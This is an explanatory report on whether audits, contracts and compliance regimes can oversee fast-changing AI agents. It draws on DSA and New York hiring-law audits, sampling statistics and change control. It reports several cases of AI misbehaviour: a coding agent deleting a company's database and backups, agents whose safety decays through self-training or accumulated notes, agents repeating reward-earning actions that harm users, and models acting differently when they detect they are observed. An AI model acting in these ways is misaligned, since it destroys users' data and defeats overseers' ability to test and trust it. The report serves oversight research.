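# Whether audits, contracts and compliance regimes can keep pace with fast-adapting algorithmic agents

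## Why speed and constant change strain oversight

An algorithmic agent is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include programs that trade shares and programs that reset an online shop's prices through the day. The newest kind, the AI agent, uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots) to plan a task and then acts through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The companies that run these agents remain answerable for the results, and outsiders hold them to account mainly through audits, contracts and compliance regimes. These methods developed for organisations that act at the speed of their staff and products that stay the same between inspections. Algorithmic agents can take many actions a second, and their behaviour can change between inspections, sometimes without anyone intending it. Regulators, auditors and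 researchers disagree about whether audits, contracts and compliance regimes can keep pace.

### Audits, contracts and compliance regimes

In an audit, someone other than a system's operators examines the system, or the company behind it, and concludes whether it meets stated requirements, as when an accountant checks a company's books. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for similar audits of the developers of the most capable AI models. Outside experts would see confidential material, verify the developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with accepted standards. Audits usually follow a fixed schedule. For internal audits, in which a separate team within a company examines its other departments, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the cross-industry norm as one review a year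 for high-risk areas and one every two to three years for low-risk ones.

A contractual control is a term in an agreement that lets one party constrain or check the other. A bank that buys an AI service can specify what the service must do, how much notice the supplier must give before changing it, which records the bank may inspect and who pays when something goes wrong. Such terms matter because few firms build an agent from start to finish. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a user such as a bank puts it to work. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and the bank may never hear about the failures. Contracts are one of the few ways to share this information, and the law sometimes relies on them to do it.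 Makers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the main categories of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that, for these suppliers, the Act relies mostly on their agreements with the providers of high-risk systems.

A compliance regime is a set of legal duties together with the documents, checks, reports and penalties that enforce them. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system, such as certain systems for courts and schools, must register it in an EU database before putting it on the market, declare that it conforms to the rules, and later report serious incidents. Authorities can demand documents, order a recall and impose fines. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system,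 so the most demanding part of the regime has not yet been applied to AI agents.

### What the instruments assume

An auditor needs a description of the system to know what to test, a buyer needs one to specify what it is buying, and a regulator has to know the intended use before it can assign a risk class. For ordinary software, an engineer can read the code and list every outside service the program can call. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that this fails for an AI agent, because the model selects the action and composes its details while the agent is running. An agent that picks among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the set may be unlimited when the agent can write and run its own code.

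Testing is of limited help because the same agent can do well in one place and badly in another. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A description of an agent can still be useful without listing every action it might take. Engineers can usually state which accounts an agent can reach and how much money it can spend, which is often what an auditor or a buyer most needs to know.

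Periodic checks also rely on behaviour staying stable between them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists this stability among the assumptions of industrial-era oversight, along with the assumptions that decisions are separate and made at human pace and that a single actor is responsible. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the drafters of the EU AI Act made a similar assumption, tacitly expecting a system's risks to stay fairly constant once it was in use.

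Finally, overseers need time to correct errors. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) describes the usual order of events, in which legislators set rules in advance, engineers build to comply, and courts or regulators assign blame afterwards. That order works when an inspector can find the defective goods or bad loans before the damage spreads too far. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the company's founder traced the loss to one instruction, which its cloud provider's system accepted and applied to the backups as well. The outage lasted 30 hours.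 PocketOS could complain to its suppliers afterwards, but the deletion was too fast for anyone to stop it by enforcing a contract or filing an incident report.

### Speed and change

Speed and change are different problems, though discussions of AI oversight often conflate them. A fast system takes many actions before anyone checks them. Its speed is measured by its action rate, the number of actions it takes per unit of time. When a system changes, the version in operation is no longer the one an auditor examined. The update rate measures how often a system's behaviour can change.

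Speed and constant change can each cause problems alone. If a trading program's code stays the same for a year, the auditor's report still describes it at the end of that year, but a flaw the auditor missed can produce thousands of bad orders in a single morning. If an AI agent handles ten refund requests a day and keeps notes on each, a supervisor can easily read every decision, but the agent may behave quite differently from when it was tested last spring. Some failures involve both speed and change. At the American brokerage Knight Capital in 2012, a faulty software release sent out a large number of unintended orders within an hour.

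An algorithmic agent can change in four ways. The most obvious is that engineers rewrite its code, standing instructions or permissions, and they normally leave a dated record of the change.

Retraining changes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. Developers usually do this deliberately, but some experimental systems retrain themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that set their own practice problems and learned from the results, and every model became less safe. They measured the safety of two small models every ten steps over 200 training steps. It declined gradually, so an inspector watching for one dramatic update would have missed the change. In a separate test, after self-training, an agent trained to operate a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

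A supplier can also replace the model behind an existing service without any change to the customer's code. Unless the contract requires notice, the customer may learn of the switch only from odd results. Reed and colleagues add that suppliers often withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons.

Existing checks are least suited to changes that come from an agent's accumulated memory or context, where neither code nor weights change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing and let it write notes on strategies drawn from its past attempts. Before this experience, the agent refused 99.4% of requests in a test set of harmful programming tasks. When it had the notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. No attacker was involved. This is one agent on one test, so the size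 of the drop may not carry over to other systems, but it shows that an agent can pass a safety test and later fail it while running the same software version.

In a further experiment, the same team wrote short work histories for seven leading models of 2025, across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even where it harmed the user or the company. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds that nobody had requested because earlier refunds had coincided with high ratings. The team wrote the histories to contain that temptation, so the 60% figure measures susceptibility and is weak evidence of how often the problem arises at work.

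Two later papers describe how such shifts happen. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that save runs that received high feedback and retrieve them for similar-looking tasks, so a bad habit that was once rewarded gets reused. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points to repeated summarising, in which each summary loses some detail and can exaggerate what remains, until a user's mild preference reads like a firm rule. Both are forms of drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or in the data it meets. A contract clause that requires notice of every "update" would miss this drift, and lawyers would struggle to say when it became a material change, one large enough to require a new test or approval.

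### How delay turns into harm

The cost of slow oversight depends on two delays. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery, and stopping delay is the time between discovering the fault and halting the actions it causes. Exposure, the expected harm done before the fault stops, is then:

*exposure = action rate × harm per action × (detection delay + stopping delay)*

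Suppose that auditors examine a system once a year and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day between audits. On average, a fault then runs for half a year, or about 15.8 million seconds, before the next audit. At 10 actions a second, the system takes about 158 million actions in that time. If each action costs somebody a cent, the average fault costs about $1.6 million before an auditor arrives.

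| How the fault comes to light | Average detection delay | Actions before discovery, at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | half a year | about 158 million |
| Special review, begun the moment the fault starts | six weeks | about 36 million |
| Weekly check | three and a half days | about 3 million |
| Automatic alarm | one minute | 600 |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives six weeks as the short end of its range for a rapid review. Even an auditor who started work at the first faulty action would report only after some 36 million of them. Cutting the detection delay to one minute reduces the loss from $1.6 million to $6, but the delay in stopping the system can then cause most of the remaining harm. If the engineer on duty needs an hour to find the right switch, the system takes another 36,000 actions, or 98% of the total.

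The calculation assumes that the yearly audit catches the fault, but auditors work from samples and can miss it. It also treats every action after the fault begins as harmful. If only one in a thousand is, the figure for a yearly audit falls to about 158,000 harmful actions. Finally, it assumes that harm is spread evenly across actions, but in the PocketOS case one action did all the damage. An alarm one second later would have prevented none of it. Only a hard block, an automatic limit that stops an action before it takes effect, could have helped. Human approval is seldom a substitute at this pace, since a reviewer facing 10 actions a second has a tenth of a second for each.

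The formula gives the harm from one fault, but how often the system is updated affects how many faults arise. A one-minute alarm also depends on someone having already written a test that detects the fault, and a test written for last month's system may miss this month's failures.

### Three proposed answers

Some writers conclude that continuous oversight must replace periodic oversight. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga (2026) write in *Agile AI governance*, written for the World Economic Forum, that governance should adapt "continuously, not periodically". *Delegation Without Living Governance* bases the case on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in which a controller whose observations arrive late loses control, however good its rules are. Engin and colleagues apply the point to public institutions. They argue that a parliament that reviews algorithmic systems once a session sees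 only how those systems behaved in the past. They want standing bodies in which software monitors at machine scale and passes decisions that need judgment to people. Reed and colleagues reach a similar view because an AI agent's mistake is hard to explain or reproduce, and so teaches a supervisor little about the next one. They concede, however, that training may reward agents for finding ways around the monitors.

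Other writers hold that existing instruments can be adapted, as they have been in other industries. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, so they propose setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-moving parts to automated monitoring. A certificate would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. Similarly, organisations certified in information security must keep their controls working, and aviation firms must seek an amendment when their operations outgrow their approval. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often than aircraft operators do, and that no consensus exists on how large a change should trigger a new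 review. Both camps see a need for live monitoring, but they disagree about whether periodic examination remains the main form of oversight, supplemented by monitoring, or keeps only a minor role.

A third position is that the systems should be slowed to a pace that people can check. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access comparable to the internal risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Such a slowdown would lower the update rate and give evaluators more time with each model, but it would not lower the action rate. An agent that takes 10 actions a second would still do so unless someone also slowed the agent.

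Two of the experts Krywko interviewed, an auditor and a law professor, doubted that evaluators placed inside a company would stay independent of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share desks and Friday drinks with staff to find it harder to be critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research laboratory Transluce, raised a problem that more time may not solve. His team found that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on how they identify the user, and answer more cautiously when they identify the user as an AI company's employee. The average effect was small, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

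## What a periodic audit can show about a changing system

Two laws already require yearly audits of software that may change between audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, each with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Neither law was written for AI agents, but hiring tools and recommender systems, such as the one that picks the next video on TikTok, can also change the day after an audit.

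### The steps of an audit

An auditor first decides which system to examine, against which requirements and over what period. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied four first-round DSA audit reports, which covered YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from August 2023 to June 2024. Anything outside an audit's scope goes unexamined. AI companies, for instance, run many versions of a model at once, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the public version may miss a riskier internal tool with wider permissions.

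The auditor then needs access to the system, which at a minimum means sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. A deeper audit also covers code, logs, training records and interviews with staff. The DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data. New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

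Nobody can check every action of a busy system, so the auditor takes a sample. In a simple random sample, every action has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the auditor first divides the actions into groups, such as languages or types of content, and samples from each. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sample should fit the risk. For example, an auditor studying election misinformation should sample posts from the weeks around an election.

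Most DSA auditors follow an international standard for their tests that grew out of financial auditing. They can inspect documents or code, watch a procedure, question staff, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure independently. Some of these tests are very modest. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes one in which the accounting firm EY inspected a notice submitted to Facebook and confirmed that the sender automatically got a receipt.

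A DSA auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on each duty, or declines to give one. Anything less than fully positive should come with recommendations and a timetable, as Google notes in its response to its second yearly audit.

An audit's conclusion is treated as valid for a set period. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. That wording does not require an earlier audit if the vendor rebuilds the tool in the second month.

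### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks *n* actions at random and finds no breach of the rules. If the system breaks the rules in a proportion *p* of its actions, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest breach rate still compatible with the result is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

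When an audit finds no breaches in a random sample, statisticians can estimate the 95% upper bound on the breach rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean cases, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that takes a million actions a day could pass the test and still commit about 1,000 breaches daily. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but auditors cannot tell from the sample.

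| Clean cases in the sample | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Daily breaches the sample cannot rule out, at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 11% | about 110,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Sekwenz and colleagues, who compared sampling methods across the first round of DSA reports, found that EY tested 25 items whenever there were more than 250 to choose from. If it found an exception, it extended the sample to at least 40. One breach in 40 gives almost the same upper bound on the breach rate as none in 25. Samples of this size suit a control that works either always or never, such as an automatic receipt, but they reveal very little about failures that occur once in a thousand cases.

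Larger samples soon take too much time if people have to judge each case. At a minute a case, 3,000 cases take 50 hours, and three million take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Software can check far more cases, but only for breaches that someone has managed to define in code.

The bound also depends on reviewers recognising every breach in the sample, and it doubles if they miss half. It counts all breaches equally, however serious they are. If an agent mostly answers questions but occasionally deletes files or makes payments, a random sample may contain hardly any of the actions that could do serious damage, so the auditor would do better to sample deletions and payments separately.

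### Why the bound lapses

The rule of three applies only when all the cases come from one unchanging system. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and the auditor spreads 3,000 cases evenly over the year. Each version then accounts for only 250 cases, so the upper bound for each is 1.2%. The audit gives no bound for the thirteenth version. The auditor can apply the old result to a new version only by showing that it behaves like the old one, which is why some regimes require fresh approval after certain updates. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new version as it accumulates notes, as happened in Shao and colleagues' test.

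KPMG, another accounting firm, ran into this problem at TikTok. The DSA requires platforms to let users change how a recommender system selects content for them, and KPMG had to judge whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period. It reported that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the system. Solarova and colleagues attribute this to recommender systems continually retraining on new data. They see it as a limit of the method that better procedures within a yearly audit would not remove. That may be too pessimistic, because KPMG could have gone back and checked if TikTok had kept a copy of each version, or a daily record of what the system recommended to a fixed set of test accounts.

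An audit is also weaker when the auditee knows the date in advance. It helps if the auditor picks dates at random and keeps them private. Burnat and Davidson (2026) found both effects in simulations, in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*.

### Auditing the organisation

Instead of testing what a system does, an auditor can examine the organisation that runs it. That means looking at its release gates (the checks a new version must pass before launch), how its staff respond to incidents, and how well it protects the system from theft and tampering. Findings of this kind usually last longer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates different kinds of audit as follows:

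| What the auditor examines | How fast the findings age | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous abilities, reliability of safety filters | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it: access controls, logging, monitoring | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance: who takes decisions and who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All of these together | Slowly | High | Medium |

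Audit findings about how easily a model can be tricked plausibly go out of date faster than findings about who has the authority to stop a release, because new ways of tricking models appear all the time and companies seldom change who holds that authority. Nobody has measured how quickly either kind of finding goes out of date.

The best argument for organisational audits is that the same release process produces every version of a system. If that process reliably catches bad versions, an audit of it also covers versions that nobody has built yet, which no sample of behaviour can do. Brundage and colleagues also give several examples of how an accurate test of a single system can mislead. A company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model that the auditor tested. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. A thief may be able to copy the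 model from a poorly defended internal server even if the public product is well defended.

An organisational audit can also measure how quickly staff respond to faults. The auditor can stage a fault and time how long staff take to notice it and then to stop the system. Shortening either delay limits the harm from later faults, whichever version of the system is running.

Critics reply that good procedures do not prove good behaviour. A company may hold every review meeting and file every form, and still release a harmful system because its safety tests are poor. An auditor who checks only the procedures learns mainly that the paperwork exists. The auditor can meet part of this objection by choosing some past releases, repeating the safety tests and checking whether the company held back the versions that should have failed.

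### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

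Employers published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen in the first six months and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that has published no audit may therefore be breaking the law, or it may have decided that the rules don't cover its tool. The title of a 2024 study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, fits this ambiguity.

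The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025 it called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer instead.

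The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had published the results.

The yearly cycle caused almost none of this. Even with weekly audits, employers could still have declared themselves exempt, and complaints would still have gone astray. The department did not routinely track audit dates, so it could not notice when an audit had expired. Tools may well have changed between audits too, but enforcement was too weak to reveal such cases.

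The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, had brought a tougher approach from the Federal Trade Commission. These changes apply to the department's work in general, and it is unclear how much of the new effort will go into hiring tools.

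### Europe's platform audits

The DSA audits are much broader. Under Article 37, each platform hires an auditor to check its compliance with a long list of duties, and the report goes to the European Commission, which can impose fines. Nineteen platforms published their first reports in late 2024. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the audits.

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviews how all nineteen reports handled the duties to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections or public health. For the most part, the auditors checked only whether the platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Only one platform, X, received a negative opinion on any of these duties.

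Holznagel found that auditors had left out much of what mattered. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY used the law's own wording as its standard, supplemented by Meta's definitions, such as 72 hours for handling complaints "without undue delay". In their reports, EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms.

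Facebook and Instagram must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that the platforms did not keep this setting after users chose it. Because of its approach, EY did not mention the problem.

Solarova and colleagues found similar weaknesses in checks on advertising to children. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure. At Meta, EY accepted the ages that users had entered themselves. Both companies received positive conclusions, while TikTok received a less favourable one where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but a company should not receive a worse opinion because its auditor was candid.

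X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the most critical. It continued to examine duties that the Commission was investigating and found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks of its recommender system. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. Albert reports that BDO withheld its conclusions on every duty under investigation.

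KPMG (2026) calculates that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 of the 21 platforms that published reports still received a negative opinion overall, probably because failing a single duty is enough for one. The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in which explanation people accept.

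Most of these failures have little to do with timing. If an auditor skips the disputed duties and uses the company's definitions, auditing monthly instead of yearly won't change the findings. TikTok's recommender system is the clearest case of a system's changes hindering an audit.

Part of the remedy may be a different kind of test, in which auditors run automated accounts that behave like users of a given age or interest and record what the platform shows them. Solarova and colleagues propose such tests, which would make auditors less dependent on what platforms say about themselves. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Auditors could repeat the tests after every change at little extra cost.

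### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how quickly the thing being checked changes, so a single claim may need several schedules. Suppose a company states that its model will not help users carry out cyberattacks. The claim depends partly on whether managers can overrule a failed safety test, which belongs in the yearly or half-yearly review. It also depends on whether the company properly tested its newest version, which calls for a review at each release. Large training runs and later adjustments to the model would also trigger reviews. Finally, the claim depends on whether the filters on the live service still have the settings that the auditors tested. These settings can change at any hour, so they have to be monitored by software. A lead auditor would be responsible for combining the results.

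Each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The auditor would also state beforehand which changes are large enough to require a new review. If one of those changes occurred, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, since this scheme would require companies to warn auditors of planned changes, as a business customer might require of its supplier by contract, and auditors to avoid overreacting to trivial ones. If New York had such a rule, an audit of a hiring tool would stop counting when the vendor rebuilt the tool, even in the second month after the audit.

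The proposal also grades audits by depth, in four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Duration | What the auditors do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, with a limited amount of internal information | Yes |
| 2 | Months at least | Add internal records, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests | A near-term goal |
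| 3 | Several years, without a break | Examine the model's internals and any other area of concern | No |
| 4 | Continuous | Verify enough to detect deliberate deception | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most advanced models and, in the near term, level 2 for those closest to the state of the art. At level 2, auditors would also use statistical checks to confirm that the model in public use is the one they tested.

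Level 2 audits may be too slow to describe a system's current behaviour. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company could replace a model before auditors finish auditing it. The level designed for continuous oversight is not yet feasible. For now, the slower parts of the proposal, such as the yearly governance review, are the easiest to put into practice.

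Event-triggered reviews require someone to decide what counts as an event. The DSA already requires platforms to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. According to Albert, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a launch. They did not say that any particular launch should have led to an assessment, since that would have meant proposing a threshold themselves. AI companies would be just as free to decide which changes need a review until auditors or regulators set a threshold.

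X's change of auditor shows that a company that chooses its own auditor can respond to criticism by hiring a different one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and payment arrangements that do not leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine. They do not choose a particular payment arrangement, but call for progress on one by the end of 2026.

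### Internal audit at AI developers

A company's own audit team could begin work on the day something changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that such a team report directly to the board, which gives it some distance from the people who build and sell the models. The team could audit yearly, half-yearly or quarterly, carry out rapid reviews in response to events, or audit continuously. It could also see material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories a reason to set up an internal audit team, because it requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

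According to the proposal, reviews of models need scarce specialists, secure access to training material and repeated testing, and they can delay a release. They may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. More frequent reviews also take more time from the engineers and safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Developers that already commission outside tests would have less to build, since much of the equipment and procedure is in place.

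An in-house audit team keeps secrets within the company but is less independent than an outside firm. The paper favours a mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

A company that wants to limit expense can choose mostly governance reviews, which are cheap and rarely delay a launch but are also the most likely to examine only the paperwork. Partly for this reason, outsiders should be cautious about relying on internal audit alone, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider it independent enough to provide credible assurance. It would be more useful as preparation for an outside audit. An internal team can keep each version of a system, record when it went into use and test it at the time, so that an outside auditor who arrives months later can check a sample of that work.

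## Deciding when an update needs a new approval

An audit or approval describes one version of a system. When the company updates the system, somebody has to decide whether the old conclusion still applies. Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but a company may update an agent every week, and most updates change very little. If it retests too rarely, the version in use may eventually have little in common with the one that passed. Many industries handle this through change control, a procedure for deciding which updates can go ahead at once and which need a new test first.

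### The steps of change control

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. Its change control would have five steps:

1. The retailer records the approved version. For an AI agent, the record covers the model, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, its safety filters and any saved memory, along with the test results that justified the approval.
2. When an engineer proposes a change, a reviewer classifies it as minor or material.
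3. If the change is material, the retailer repeats the tests that it could affect, and whoever approved the old version decides on the new one.
4. The engineers release the new version and log the time, so that an investigator can later match each refund to the version that granted it.
5. The retailer monitors the new version for faults, and also for changes in behaviour that no engineer proposed.

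The classification in step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. The company usually makes it, and has to spend time and money if it labels a change "material". The label should depend on how the change affects the agent's behaviour rather than on the length of the edit, because one added line can give the agent permission to delete customer records, while a long rewrite of its instructions may leave its decisions as they were. But nobody knows the effect until they have run some tests. One option is to run a short, cheap set of tests on every change and save the full set for changes that noticeably shift the agent's behaviour.

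### What counts as a material change

EU trading firms already have to decide which updates need a new approval. In February, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for national supervisors of algorithmic trading. Under the briefing, a change to an algorithm, trading system or trading strategy is material if it "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture". Firms must approve and record each material change, log when they made it, and test again afterwards. The briefing is not binding, but it explains how ESMA interprets binding rules.

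ESMA lists six types of change after which a firm should consider retesting:

| Type of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets the price, timing or size of an order |
| Execution | Order types, the way the algorithm splits large orders, routing |
| Scope | Use on new financial instruments, trading venues or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alerts, the logic of the emergency stop |
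| Outside dependencies | A new supplier or data feed, changes to the trading system or to access |
| Adaptive components | Retraining or modifying a machine learning model |

The last two rows cover changes that a narrower definition might miss. A firm that has retrained its model or switched to another supplier's data cannot skip the test just because its own code hasn't changed.

The definition still leaves firms a lot of discretion. Read literally, the word "may" covers almost any edit, and no firm could retest after every edit. ESMA sets no threshold for how much behaviour has to change, and describes retesting after the listed changes as good practice to "consider". Firms also have some say over what they count as one strategy. ESMA complains that some lump many instruments and venues into one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Both practices make it harder for a supervisor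 to tell which strategy changed and whether the firm tested it.

In its briefing, ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It tells firms to manage this risk but does not say how.

### Small changes that add up

The retailer's agent approves 60% of refund requests when it passes its first test. The retailer decides that an update is material if it changes this rate by more than 2 percentage points. It then releases one update a month, each of which raises the rate by 0.5 points. None triggers a retest, because the reviewer compares each update with the previous month's version. After a year the agent approves 66% of requests, a change of three times the threshold.

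The obvious fix is to compare each new version with the last approved version. The first four updates then differ from it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the fifth, at 2.5 points, needs a retest. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline, and the next retest comes at the tenth update. The retailer does two full retests in the year instead of twelve, which costs far less.

Small changes add up this quickly only when they move the rate in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.5 points, then after twelve updates the rate would typically be about 1.7 points (0.5 × √12) from where it started, still under the threshold. But updates to an agent often move the rate in the same direction because its developers keep rewarding the same thing. If customers give higher ratings when they get their money back and the retailer trains the agent on those ratings,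 most updates will make it more likely to give refunds.

Comparing each update with the last approved version can let small changes add up, because each approval resets the comparison. A reviewer who finds every 2.5-point step acceptable will still approve a large total change. To prevent this, the retailer can also set a fixed limit, such as not letting the share of requests approved exceed 65% unless senior managers decide to allow it.

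The comparison also misses changes the retailer doesn't measure. The overall rate could stay at 60% while approvals rise by 6 points for customers who write in English and fall by 6 points for an equally large group who write in Polish. Chance can also produce a difference between versions. If the retailer tests each version on a separate random sample of 1,000 requests, the difference between the two approval rates has a margin of error of about 4 points, twice the threshold. Testing both versions on the same requests removes much of this noise.

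Finally, an agent that keeps notes may change without an update. The retailer could save a copy of the agent with its notes every week and test the copy as if it were a new version. The requests can also change, for example after a faulty product goes on sale, and a comparison on last year's requests would not show how the agent handles the new ones. Detecting a change in the requests takes statistical tests on live data.

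### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, makers of medical devices can get approval for some updates before building them. Normally a maker must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

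The number of devices helps explain the appeal. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, including about 279 a year since the start of 2023. If the makers of just 400 devices retrained them twice a year, and each retraining needed its own application, the FDA would receive 800 extra applications a year, almost three times the number of AI devices it now authorises annually.

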